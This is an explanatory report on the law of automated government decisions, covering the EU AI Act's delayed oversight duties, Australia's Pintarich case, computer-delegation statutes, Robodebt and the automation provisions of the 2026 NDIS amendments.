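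But she could obtain the explanation only after the decision, and the article doesn't oblige the agency to reconsider anything. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, an academic research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR's equivalent and covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, is more hopeful. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing why an organisation made them, and that explanations must be good enough to let them do so.

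### Are design duties better than individual rights?

There is a reasonable case for regulating the system instead of individual decisions. A right to a human decision-maker helps only the people who use it. A successful complaint from Ruth might change only her own award, but if the provider added a box for recent changes at home, every applicant in her position would benefit. The provider is also the only party that can build a usable override, and it can do so before anyone goes without care. Aziz Huq similarly argues for testing whole systems instead of rechecking single cases.

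The agency and its supplier owe these duties to regulators, not to Ruth. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but it regulates AI systems and does not award care hours. Outside biometrics, providers of the systems in Annex III assess their own compliance, without an independent check beforehand. Each member state also decides to what extent regulators can fine its public authorities. A badly designed system could therefore stay in use for years if the regulator is occupied with other cases.

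Individual cases also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. SCHUFA and the Dun & Bradstreet case each began with one person's complaint. Design duties probably achieve more against errors that repeat across thousands of files, because a supervisor can see those in the data. They help much less when a relevant fact was never recorded, such as the daughter's departure, unless the system is designed so that an official asks about it.

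### The delay to December 2027

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them when it adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 8 July. The rules on classification, system requirements and the duties of providers and deployers will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

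The legislators blamed late technical standards, missing guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Commission was partly responsible because it missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines. According to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, this lag was a key reason for the hurry to pass the amendments, and more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

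Standards matter because the Act requires only that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". Harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the EU has published the reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The entry for it by DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a public comment deadline of 7 October.

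The draft may give the care agency little guidance on staffing. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and that it is not specific to any sector. It could therefore help a supplier design an override screen, but it is unlikely to specify how many care files an official can properly assess in a morning.

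CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up certain AI standards. The European standards bodies can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, and leave the comments for the next version. A first edition could then come out with known weaknesses. Even a finished standard does not create the presumption of conformity by itself. Members had finished voting on the quality management standard by June 2026, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed it as not harmonised under the Act.

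Official guidance on oversight is also incomplete. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the duties themselves is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Commission planned to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*. The Act also requires it to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. In the meantime, some national bodies have written their own, such as the *Human oversight guideline* by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

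### Systems that public bodies already use

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was in use before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

The amendments also clarified that if a supplier lawfully sold one copy of a system before December 2027, later copies of the same type and model count as older systems too, as long as the design stays the same. The care agency could therefore buy its system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. It is less clear whether retraining a model on another year of awards would be a significant change in its design. If so, the duties would begin at once, which gives the agency a reason to put off improvements, including a better screen for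 its officials.

The postponement covered only the first three sections of Chapter III, so it did not include the right to an explanation, which is in Article 86 in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, so formally Ruth can already use it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. If she asked for an explanation now, the agency could reply that its system is not yet legally high-risk. It could add that the Act does not yet apply to its system because the system is an older one.

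## Pintarich and whether a computer-generated letter is a decision

European rules presuppose that a decision exists and regulate how much of it a person must make. In the case of Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, the dispute was over whether a decision had been made at all. He had a letter that appeared to settle his tax debt for about 317,000 dollars less than he owed, but the Federal Court held that the tax office had never decided to waive that amount. Software had generated the letter, and no official had read it before it was sent.

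### A debt with interest

When someone pays tax late in Australia, the law automatically adds a general interest charge, which compounds daily. The tax office can't stop the charge from accruing, but it has discretion to remit (cancel or refund) all or part of it (Tax Ombudsman, *In the interest of fairness*, 2026).

Section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act limits when the tax office may remit interest on a late payment. The office may do so if the taxpayer took reasonable steps to limit the effects of whatever caused the delay, but if the taxpayer caused it, remission must also be fair and reasonable. It may also remit interest if special circumstances make that fair and reasonable, or if remission is "otherwise appropriate". Someone has to weigh the taxpayer's circumstances to apply these tests.

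The Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), sets out the facts. Pintarich had not filed his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for $1,156,787.72, about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to remit all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who had the legal authority to grant it in full. Celantano didn't know this, because an internal policy capped remissions by officers at his level at $75,000.

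Celantano telephoned Pintarich in early December, and they understood their agreement differently. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

Celantano then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The letter, dated 8 December 2014, carried the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. The sum was only $17,352.68 more than the tax alone. Celantano later testified that he had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got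 into it.

The bank lent Pintarich the money because of the letter, and he paid on the last permitted day. When his accountant asked about the interest a few weeks later, Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the request. In May 2015 the office refused to remit most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90 within 14 days. It reconsidered twice, and in May 2016 it remitted a small amount, partly because the "payout figure" had led Pintarich to borrow. It also pointed out, reasonably, that later statements of account had shown interest still accruing, and three of those went out before he paid.

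Pintarich asked the Federal Court to set aside the 2016 decision. To win, he had to prove that the tax office had already granted him remission under section 8AAG in December 2014, in which case it had no power to decide the matter again. The case therefore depended on whether the letter was, or at least recorded, a decision, not on whether he deserved remission.

Justice Tracey rejected Pintarich's claim in August 2017. In his view, the most natural reading of the letter was that Pintarich had to pay the tax and the interest that would accrue by the end of January, with the older interest still to be settled. He would have rejected the claim even on Pintarich's reading, because the letter was not a decision. To decide the request, an officer had to consider the reasons for it, apply section 8AAG and be satisfied that they had the authority to decide. Celantano had done none of this by 8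 December. He worked through the grounds for remission only the following April, in a memorandum to a more senior officer.

### A test from an asylum case

Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia heard Pintarich's appeal in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). They all disagreed with Justice Tracey about the letter, and held that it naturally meant the lump sum would discharge both the tax and the interest. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington nevertheless dismissed the appeal. They held that a decision to remit interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an "objective manifestation" of that conclusion. The letter could satisfy the second requirement, but Celantano had not reached any conclusion about remission.

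The majority took this test from the Federal Court of Australia's *Semunigus v The Minister for Immigration & Multicultural Affairs* (1999). Getachew Semunigus, an Ethiopian student, had applied for protection in Australia. On 12 June 1998 a member of the Refugee Review Tribunal signed a decision against him and handed it to the registry staff. Later that day, at 4.39 pm, his adviser sent more material. If the tribunal had already made its decision, it no longer had the power to consider the new material.

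Justice Finn held that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then performing an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The member had done both by the time the new material arrived, so Semunigus lost. But the dispute was only about when the member's conclusion became final, and nobody had suggested that he signed the decision without thinking about the case. Justice Finn also adopted the test only "for present purposes" and warned against trying to define a decision exhaustively, because the context matters.

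Semunigus appealed and lost again. In *Semunigus v Minister for Immigration & Multicultural Affairs* (Federal Court of Australia, 2000), Justice Spender accepted the test but thought the member could probably still have retrieved his signed decision from the registry. Two judges could therefore apply the test to the same facts and disagree, even in the kind of dispute the test came from.

The majority in *Pintarich* acknowledged that *Semunigus* concerned a different issue, but saw no reason not to apply its test to the remission of interest. Several later judgments had approved the test, including one from 2017 joined by Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*. The majority accepted that Celantano had decided to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay, but considered remission a separate request that required its own conclusion.

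Pintarich's lawyers relied on a case about beach polo. Two organisations had applied to the Shire of Broome in Western Australia for permits to hold a tournament on the same beach on the same day, and the shire granted one permit. A court held that the shire had thereby decided to refuse the other, even without considering the refusal separately. The majority in Pintarich answered that granting one permit necessarily ruled out the other. They added that the polo case was about what counts as a "decision" under legislation on review, whereas Pintarich's was about whether the tax office had used its power.

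At the hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich also wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. He did, but all three judges refused permission because he had not raised these arguments at the trial, where the tax office might have called different evidence in response. The ruling therefore does not settle whether another taxpayer could win on either ground.

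The majority conceded that people might see the result as unfair and that it might make official letters less reliable. They gave three reasons not to worry too much: the situation was unlikely to arise often, an agency would normally need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion, and this letter did not expressly mention the remission request.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

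Justice Kerr accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but denied that this is what makes something a decision. He pointed out that most arguments about the nature of a decision arise when someone challenges one as legally defective, and judges then explain what a proper decision requires. An improper decision, which lawyers call a purported decision, can still have practical effects until a court sets it aside. He thought the court had to identify the minimum that proper and purported decisions share, and that *Semunigus* did not address this.

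Under his own objective test, a court should ask whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. It should also look closely at the circumstances. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test because everyone could see he had no power to issue one.

Justice Kerr considered Pintarich's letter a decision. The office had assigned the remission request to Celantano, who had the authority to grant it. Celantano discussed it with Pintarich and his accountant, then deliberately used the office's system to create and send a letter about the outcome. Nothing in those discussions would have warned Pintarich that the letter was wrong. Justice Kerr compared it to a letter that an official dictates and then signs without noticing that it has come back with the wrong text. He thought such a letter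 would still express a decision, just as a court order is a decision even if its wording differs from what the judges intended.

The dictation example is a strong argument because it involves no automation. On the majority's reasoning, a typist's mistake could also mean that no decision had been made, so long as the official could prove what he had meant to say. Justice Kerr thought it contrary to basic principles of administrative law to let officials renounce their own letters. People could not safely rely on official correspondence if its legal effect depended on something in an official's mind that they could not discover.

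Justice Kerr also found it artificial to split the letter in two. The tax office accepted that it had made a decision about the payment date, but denied that the same letter contained a decision about interest. The majority regarded these as answers to two separate requests. Justice Kerr thought they were intertwined, because Celantano had proposed or accepted the payment arrangement while dealing with the request for remission. He was also concerned about the bank, which had no part in the case and might not have lent the money without the letter.

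Finally, he observed that government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, often with no human involved until someone sought a review. Some statutes expressly allowed computers to decide. He said the expectation that a person thinks first and then announces a conclusion might soon be an "artefact of the past", so the legal idea of a decision could not remain static. For the same reason, he doubted the majority's prediction that cases like this would be rare.

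This part of Justice Kerr's reasoning is less directly relevant to the facts. The tax office's software had put an officer's figures into standard text. It had not assessed Pintarich's circumstances or worked out whether he deserved remission. Recognising a machine's assessment as a decision would be a larger step than holding an agency to a letter that its officer chose to send, and Justice Kerr could have reached his result without taking that step.

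Under Justice Kerr's dissent, a clerical error could cost the public more than 300,000 dollars, but not every mistake would have to stand. In some circumstances, an agency can treat a seriously defective decision as having no legal effect and make a new one. The tax office might have argued that Celantano's decision was defective because he had never considered the grounds in section 8AAG. Instead, it argued that there was no decision at all, and Justice Kerr held that the court could not decide in its favour on an argument it had not made. Pintarich might therefore have lost even under the dissent's approach if the office had made that argument.

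An agency that wants to disown a letter would have to identify a legal defect in the decision under Justice Kerr's approach, but under the majority's it can rely on evidence of what its own officer was thinking. Celantano could not remember the telephone call by the trial, so the court relied on his notes and on what he did afterwards. An applicant will seldom have equally good evidence about an official's state of mind.

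### The High Court and the tax office

The High Court refused Pintarich special leave, the permission he needed to appeal further, on 17 October 2018. According to Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018), the court found that his appeal had insufficient prospects of success. The refusal left him with the debt, but it did not make the majority's reasoning a High Court precedent.

A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, complained that arguing over whether a decision had been made was no practical help in running a modern tax system. At a Senate hearing, Senator Eric Abetz asked whether the tax office should admit its mistakes instead of making taxpayers bear the consequences. Accountants Daily reported that the Tax Commissioner, Chris Jordan, "absolutely agreed".

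In 2019 the tax office published a statement on the ruling. It had replaced the unclear wording in the template and promised to review all its letters about payment plans. It also disclosed that the system had not let Celantano see or change the letter before it went out, as Lian reports in *'Fulsome survey of facts and evidence' required*. So although he had the legal power to decide the whole request, he could not have read or corrected the letter generated from his own data before it was sent.

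The office had used the same template 82,217 times in the year to October 2018. Most of those letters may have been accurate, and the number doesn't show how many recipients misunderstood them. But an error in a template can affect everyone whose circumstances it does not fit, so the majority's view that the problem would seldom arise is harder to accept.

The office also advised taxpayers to interpret its letters in light of all the facts and evidence. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* objects that the office should tell taxpayers what it has decided rather than leave them to work it out. The advice would have been of little use to Pintarich in December 2014, because some of the most important evidence was in Celantano's notes. The firm adds that the uncertainty could also hurt the office, since taxpayers might argue that an apparently clear decision against them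 was not a decision because the officer had failed to consider everything relevant.

### How much the ruling covers

On a narrow reading, *Pintarich* establishes only that an officer who was still considering a request had not yet granted it. The tax office takes this view, and its statement stressed that an individual officer was responsible for the decision and that the case did not involve an "intelligent" decision-making system. On a broad reading, no output can be a decision unless a human has first reached the conclusion it expresses. A computer's output alone would then count as a decision only if a statute treated it as an official's decision.

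The narrow reading fits the judgment better. The majority framed their test as a requirement for remission under section 8AAG, and accepted that it might not apply to every issue. Section 8AAG requires the Commissioner to be "satisfied" of certain things, which suggests a state of mind. The majority noted that the lack of this satisfaction might be a further reason to find no decision, though they did not rely on it. A statute that simply grants a payment to everyone over 65 does not require anyone to be "satisfied" in this way.

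But the majority also described the two elements as "generally involved" in making a decision, and that description is not specific to tax. An agency's lawyer could cite it in a dispute about an automated refusal, even though Pintarich did not involve one.

Even the narrow reading could harm someone like Ruth. Suppose an official is still considering her case when the agency's software sends her a letter awarding 14 hours a week. She cancels her private carer. The agency then says that the official had not made up his mind, and awards her nine hours. If a court applied *Pintarich*, the requirement that a human make up their mind would protect the agency, which could take back the extra hours without having to show that the first award was unlawful.

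The broad reading creates a different problem if the letter goes against Ruth. The Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, the federal statute that Pintarich used, lets people challenge certain administrative decisions in court. If a program refused her any care and no official had considered her application, the agency might argue that there was no decision to challenge. The lack of human involvement, which is what she would want to complain about, would then make the refusal harder to review.

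This danger is real but easy to exaggerate. The majority said that cases about which decisions are reviewable under the 1977 Act were of little help in Pintarich's dispute, and they set the polo case aside partly because it concerned review legislation. A later court could therefore hold that an automated refusal is a "decision" for review purposes, even if it is not a proper use of the agency's power. The Act also lets people go to court when an agency has failed to make a decision it has a duty to make, and the constitution provides a separate way to challenge federal officers.

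Ruth might even use the broad reading to argue that the agency had never decided her application, and ask a court to order it to do so. If she won, a person would have to reach a conclusion about her case, but she would have to go to court first and would have no care in the meantime. That person could also give her case very little thought. The majority required a conclusion but did not require it to be careful, so an officer who glanced at the computer's proposal and agreed with it would probably have made a decision.

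### Changing the idea of a decision

Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls the High Court's refusal of special leave a missed opportunity to reconsider what a decision is. She argues that the concept should evolve to reflect how agencies actually work, because people will lose trust in government if officials can retract what a computer has sent them. She also doubts that such cases will stay rare, since errors in code or data can affect many kinds of automated systems. She endorses the direction of Justice Kerr's dissent but doesn't propose a new definition.

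A court could achieve much of this by separating two questions that the majority's test combines. It could first ask, as Justice Kerr did, whether the agency had issued something that people would reasonably take to be a decision. If so, the person affected could seek review. The court could then ask whether the statute required an official to exercise judgement and whether anyone had. The lack of human thought would then be a reason to set aside the refusal Ruth received, rather than a reason not to hear her case.

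Federal Court judge Melissa Perry has taken a similar view of the second question. In *Lessons from Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Perry (2025) says that if a machine purported to exercise a discretion that a statute gives to an officer, the result would probably be invalid. She thinks generative AI can imitate the exercise of a discretion and write reasons to match, but she calls this "smoke and mirrors". Her legal point does not depend on how well the machine performs, because the statute gives the power to the officer. She also worries that governments will respond by writing fewer discretions into the law.

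This approach would not necessarily help someone in Pintarich's position. If a beneficial letter is invalid because no official exercised the discretion, the agency may still be able to withdraw it. Pintarich needed protection for having relied on the letter, which is why the late arguments about contract and reliance mattered. Changing the definition of a decision would do more for people challenging an automated refusal than for those trying to keep an automated concession.

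The tax office has since obtained firmer legal support for some of its automated concessions. It had long programmed its systems to remit small amounts of interest, and to help whole groups of taxpayers after natural disasters, without an officer considering each account. The Australian Taxation Office's *Taxation Administration (Remedial Power* (2023) modified section 8AAG to remove any doubt that the Commissioner could make such decisions for a whole class of taxpayers, even before the interest fell due. Officials still reach a conclusion, but only once for the whole class, and the software applies it to each account. The modification expires in October 2028.

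A taxpayer who, like Pintarich, asks for remission because of personal circumstances still needs an officer to consider those circumstances. The tax office received 126,000 remission requests in the 2025 financial year, and taxpayers cannot get merits review of a refusal. The Tax Ombudsman examined 20 cases and found that the letters often failed to explain the decision, even where internal notes showed that an officer had considered the request in detail. Officers had relied heavily on standard paragraphs, though some taxpayers suspected that AI had written their letters. Some officers were reluctant to change the template because they regarded its wording as approved.

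## Australian statutes that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

A statute can avoid the dispute in *Pintarich* by providing that a program's output counts as an official's decision. A court then doesn't need to look for a mental process, because the output is legally a decision even without one.

Such a clause is called a computer-delegation provision, although "delegation" is a little misleading, since a human delegate has to use their own judgement. The clause first lets the head of an agency arrange for a program to make certain decisions. Australia's social security legislation has done this since 2001, when Parliament added a section headed "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions", as quoted by the Attorney-General's Department. The clause then attributes the program's decisions to the head of the agency. The usual wording is that a decision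 by the program "is taken to be made by" that person. Drafters use "is taken to be" to treat something as true even if it isn't.

Suppose the home care statute contained such a clause. The program works out Ruth's nine hours and sends the letter. In law, the head of the agency has made the decision, although he has never heard of Ruth. This does help her, because she knows whose decision to challenge and the agency can't avoid review by proving that nobody had made up their mind.

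As of November 2024, the department had counted 46 such provisions, in areas including social security, migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Some only authorise automation, while more recent ones tend to add safeguards. The department's examples of decisions suitable for automation include registering a business name and approving low-risk noise certificates for drones, and few applicants for either would mind having no official involved.

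### Someone to answer for the decision

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), last updated in March, sets out the instructions that the government's bill drafters need from agencies that want a new provision. The statute must expressly authorise the system and nominate, by position or title, a natural person with ultimate responsibility for the decision, usually the minister or someone senior in the agency. The guidance also allows the agency itself to be nominated if it is a separate legal entity, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a natural person.

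An agency should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before it asks for a clause that covers discretion or evaluative judgement. The guidance warns that Senate committees will check whether a program might apply preset criteria inflexibly to decisions that need individual attention. It also calls for safeguards, but leaves the department to decide what they are. The note is a starting point for people who instruct drafters, not a statement of official policy.

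Under the *Carltona* principle, a minister answers for a decision that an official has considered. Under a computer-delegation provision, the minister or department head still answers for the decision, but no official has to consider it. The nominated person must hold an office, but need not look at the case or take any other action before the decision takes effect.

### Robodebt and the call for a general law

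Robodebt harmed people even though someone was answerable for it. The New Daily (2025) reports that the scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, that many of them were falsely accused of owing money, and that the scheme was linked to several suicides.

The scheme's basic error was to spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. A student might live on benefits for the first half of a tax year, then find a job and earn 26,000 dollars in the second half. Averaging would give her 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. The system would therefore calculate that she had been overpaid, and she would have to prove otherwise.

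The social security clause of 2001 was in force throughout, but it could not make these debts lawful. It only lets a program make decisions that the Secretary could lawfully make, and the Secretary could not create a debt from an average that gave little indication of what someone had earned in a given fortnight. A deeming clause settles who made a decision but does not affect whether it was right.

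In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry, criticised the piecemeal way Parliament had authorised automation. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). Under the same recommendation, people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review. Departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works, and should make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias (recommendation 17.2).

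Both recommendations asked the government only to "consider" reform, and neither asked for an official to decide each case. The government agreed to consider the framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and gave the Attorney-General's Department money to develop one. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary of the results in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* in August 2025. The next important legislation on automated decisions covered a single scheme.

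### What a program may decide in the disability scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disability. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The bill was mainly meant to slow growth in the scheme's cost, but it also contained Australia's most ambitious provisions so far for delegating decisions to computers. Parliament passed it on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS. The automation provisions took effect a week later.

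Under section 59B, the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may arrange in writing for programs to take "administrative action" under certain provisions, subject to the chief executive's oversight. Administrative action includes making all or part of a decision, refusing to make one, and giving notice of one. It expressly includes actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Whatever the program does counts, for all purposes, as done by the chief executive.

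The reference to a state of mind can cover routine checks and need not imply that software is conscious. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), in which the government explains each clause, gives an example. The agency must not pay a claim unless the chief executive is "satisfied" that an eligible person made it, in the approved form and on time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, but a program can check a form and a date. After *Pintarich*, a cautious drafter has good reason to state in the statute that a program can meet this requirement.

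Section 59D limits how programs may handle these evaluative questions. The chief executive must first make a "standard operating procedure instrument", which lists circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. The chief executive must be satisfied that the list is consistent with how they might decide, and that the circumstances are objective enough for a program to establish. Cases that don't fit the list go to a person. For example, a program might approve cheap equipment from a pre-approved list if it fits the participant's existing plan, and refer everything else to an official.

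This is much closer to a table of rules than to a machine with discretion. It would probably rule out a system like the one that proposes Ruth's hours, because nobody can write down in advance which outcome always follows from a pattern in ten years of awards. But the care agency could replace that system with a table that gives nine hours to anyone over 80 who lives alone and cannot climb stairs. Ruth would fit the table, so her file would not go to an official even though her daughter's departure makes her case unusual. The program refers only cases that fall outside the listed circumstances, not unusual cases within them.

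In the disability scheme, for example, a program may reject a claim because paying it would exceed the funding in the participant's plan. A separate rule allows the agency to pay more than the plan provides if the participant has been a victim of fraud, and according to the memorandum, a human would "likely" make that decision. The program could correctly apply the funding limit to someone whose provider had used up her funding with false claims. She would benefit from the exception only if somebody connected the rejection to the fraud.

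The limit in section 59D also depends on what software can do, because a circumstance qualifies if it is objective enough for a program to establish whether it exists. In 2001 that meant a date or an amount. A language model can now process a therapist's report and output whether the patient can wash without help, and the chief executive might be satisfied that this is objective enough too. The section could therefore allow much more automation in five years' time without Parliament amending it.

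### Which decisions, and who can add to them

The Act itself designates four sections that programs may apply. Three concern claims, payments and price limits. The fourth, section 33, covers what goes into a participant's plan under the older planning rules. The government has said it needs to automate only the sorting of supports into groups under section 33, but the Act designates the whole section, so it appears to permit more automation than that.

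The minister can designate further provisions by legislative instrument, which either house of Parliament can disallow. If a provision involves discretion or judgement, the minister must be satisfied that designating it is "appropriate", which the Act does not define. The government said it had left out provisions where it did not yet know how automation would work. These include the sections that will set budgets under a new planning system from April 2027, which matter far more to most participants than invoice processing. The government is also considering automatic checks of applicants' age and residence. The residence check could have trouble with cases like Ruth's winters abroad, because a registered address does not always settle where somebody lives.

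The government's main reason for the provisions is the number of claims. The agency processes more than 660,000 a day, many of them already with the help of computers, and according to the memorandum, officials could not do this by hand. Even at one minute per claim, which would allow little consideration, the work would occupy nearly 1,500 officials full time. The government's argument is convincing for routine invoices, because most participants probably want their carers paid promptly more than they want an official to review the invoice.

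High volume is a weaker argument for automating decisions about plans and budgets. The agency makes far fewer of these decisions, each has a much greater effect, and the facts are harder to reduce to a list.

### One chief executive and many claims

Before the bill passed, the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, sent a Senate committee a detailed criticism of the automation provisions. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, wrote that they knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly authorised automated systems to make discretionary decisions. They thought people should generally make decisions that require discretion, evaluative judgement or a state of mind, unless automation unambiguously benefited the person affected.

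Parliament did not adopt that rule. On 1 July the House of Representatives made one change to the automation provisions, to require the chief executive to publish a proposed operating procedure on the agency's website seven days before making it. The Senate amended the bill on 18 August, but none of the changes listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation. The Greens and crossbenchers still considered these powers too broad, according to abilityNEWS. The institute's main objections to the bill therefore also apply to the Act.

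The institute argued that the operating procedure is a poor safeguard because Parliament can disallow the minister's instruments but not the procedure. Seven days' notice lets disability groups read a procedure, but the chief executive has no duty to invite comments or answer them. The institute also complained that all the government's examples showed a program rejecting claims, and said rejections need more human oversight than approvals. The revised memorandum includes an example of a program approving cheap equipment, but the Act does not distinguish between approvals and rejections, so a program may make either.

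The most practical objection is about how mistakes get corrected. A chief executive who is satisfied that a program's action was not "correct or preferable" may substitute another and backdate it to the day of the original. This could give a participant everything she should have had. But the chief executive cannot delegate any of the powers over automation, including this one, and according to the memorandum they are the only powers in the statute with such an explicit ban. Brennan and colleagues predicted a bottleneck. If programs got just one claim in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would face 66 errors a day while also running a scheme of more than 50 billion dollars a year.

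The government made the powers non-delegable to keep responsibility at the most senior level. That is a sensible reason for reserving the decision to automate, but it makes much less sense for correcting individual claims, because an official who notices a mistake cannot use the substitution power to fix it. The Act also does not require the chief executive to consider a request for substitution. The institute proposed letting officers make these corrections, which would have kept the chief executive responsible for the system while leaving individual files to more junior staff with time to read them.

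Participants keep their existing rights of review. The institute feared that the Act would restrict internal review, because the chief executive is deemed to have made every automated decision, and someone involved in a decision normally cannot review it. Section 59B(6) deals with this by allowing the chief executive to review these decisions personally. Other officials should also be able to review them, since the ban on delegation covers only the powers over automation. Where the statute gives no right to merits review of an action, the new provisions don't create one, but the participant can complain, or go to court if the action was unlawful.

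Review is worth having in this scheme. The institute cites figures from the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews the merits of federal decisions, showing that the agency's original decision changed in 73 per cent of the cases people brought against it in 2024–25. People who appeal are not a random sample, so this doesn't mean the agency gets most decisions wrong. But officials were supposed to have considered each of those cases, and a program that copies how officials usually decide may copy their errors.

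### Safeguards without consequences

The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that computer programs do only what the chief executive could validly do. Those steps might include legal checks, testing and audits, and the minister can make some of them compulsory. If another rule requires the agency to notify someone of a decision, the agency must say in the notice that a computer program made the decision.

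However, section 59E provides that failing to do any of this does not affect the validity of what the program did. The government wanted to prevent a missed audit, for example, from casting doubt on thousands of payments a day. It would be absurd if a carer had to return her wages because someone had left a sentence out of a letter. But the Act also protects refusals, though it could have given this protection to payments alone.

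A participant cannot have an automated refusal set aside merely because nobody tested the program properly. She can still challenge a refusal that breaks another rule, for example because it was based on the wrong price limit. She might also have an argument if the chief executive never made an operating procedure for a decision that needed one, because the protection in section 59E does not mention that duty.

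If the agency fails to tell the claimant that a program refused her claim, she may be able to work it out, according to the memorandum, from the operating procedures and the list of automated provisions on the agency's website. That seems optimistic, because a person who is managing a serious disability and an unpaid carer is unlikely to start by searching the Federal Register of Legislation.

The chief executive must also report each year on the "kinds" of automated action that turned out to be wrong and the "kinds" of substitutions made, but the report could leave out how many there were. Brennan and colleagues had asked for independent tests before and after a system goes into use, with published error rates. Parliament could then have judged much better whether the chief executive's oversight was working.

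The government's memorandum calls human oversight "central" to these provisions. This is true in one sense, because the chief executive chooses what to automate, approves the rules and can correct the results. This is oversight of a system, like much of what the EU's AI Act requires. But if a claim fits the listed circumstances, the refusal takes effect without anyone having to act. The one person with the special power to replace the refusal has almost no time to use that power, and will usually have no information about the claim unless somebody complains.

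### The general framework, three years later

On 20 July 2026, while the NDIS bill was still before the Senate, the Australian Government announced its *AI Consumer safety priorities*. One was to "develop" a framework, led by the Attorney-General, to improve the regulation of automated decisions in federal agencies. The verb may matter, because in the same list the government promised to "legislate" a digital duty of care for AI companies, but it promised no legislation and gave no date for the framework on its own decisions. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended such a framework three years earlier.

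A narrower duty, created by amendments to the Privacy Act, takes effect on 10 December 2026. Barrett's *AI in the NDIS* explains that organisations must then disclose in their privacy policies where they use personal information in programs that make, or substantially assist in making, decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. Unlike the notice rule in the NDIS Act, this duty covers programs that only advise an official. But the disclosure covers only an organisation's general practice, so a participant would learn that the agency uses such programs, not what one did with her claim.

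Kate Chaney, the independent member of parliament whose constituents wanted officials to keep making discretionary decisions, introduced her own bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, on 7 September. It would set one standard for all federal departments and agencies and implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main elements as transparency about where agencies use automation, mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. The oversight and override requirement goes beyond what the Royal Commission asked for.

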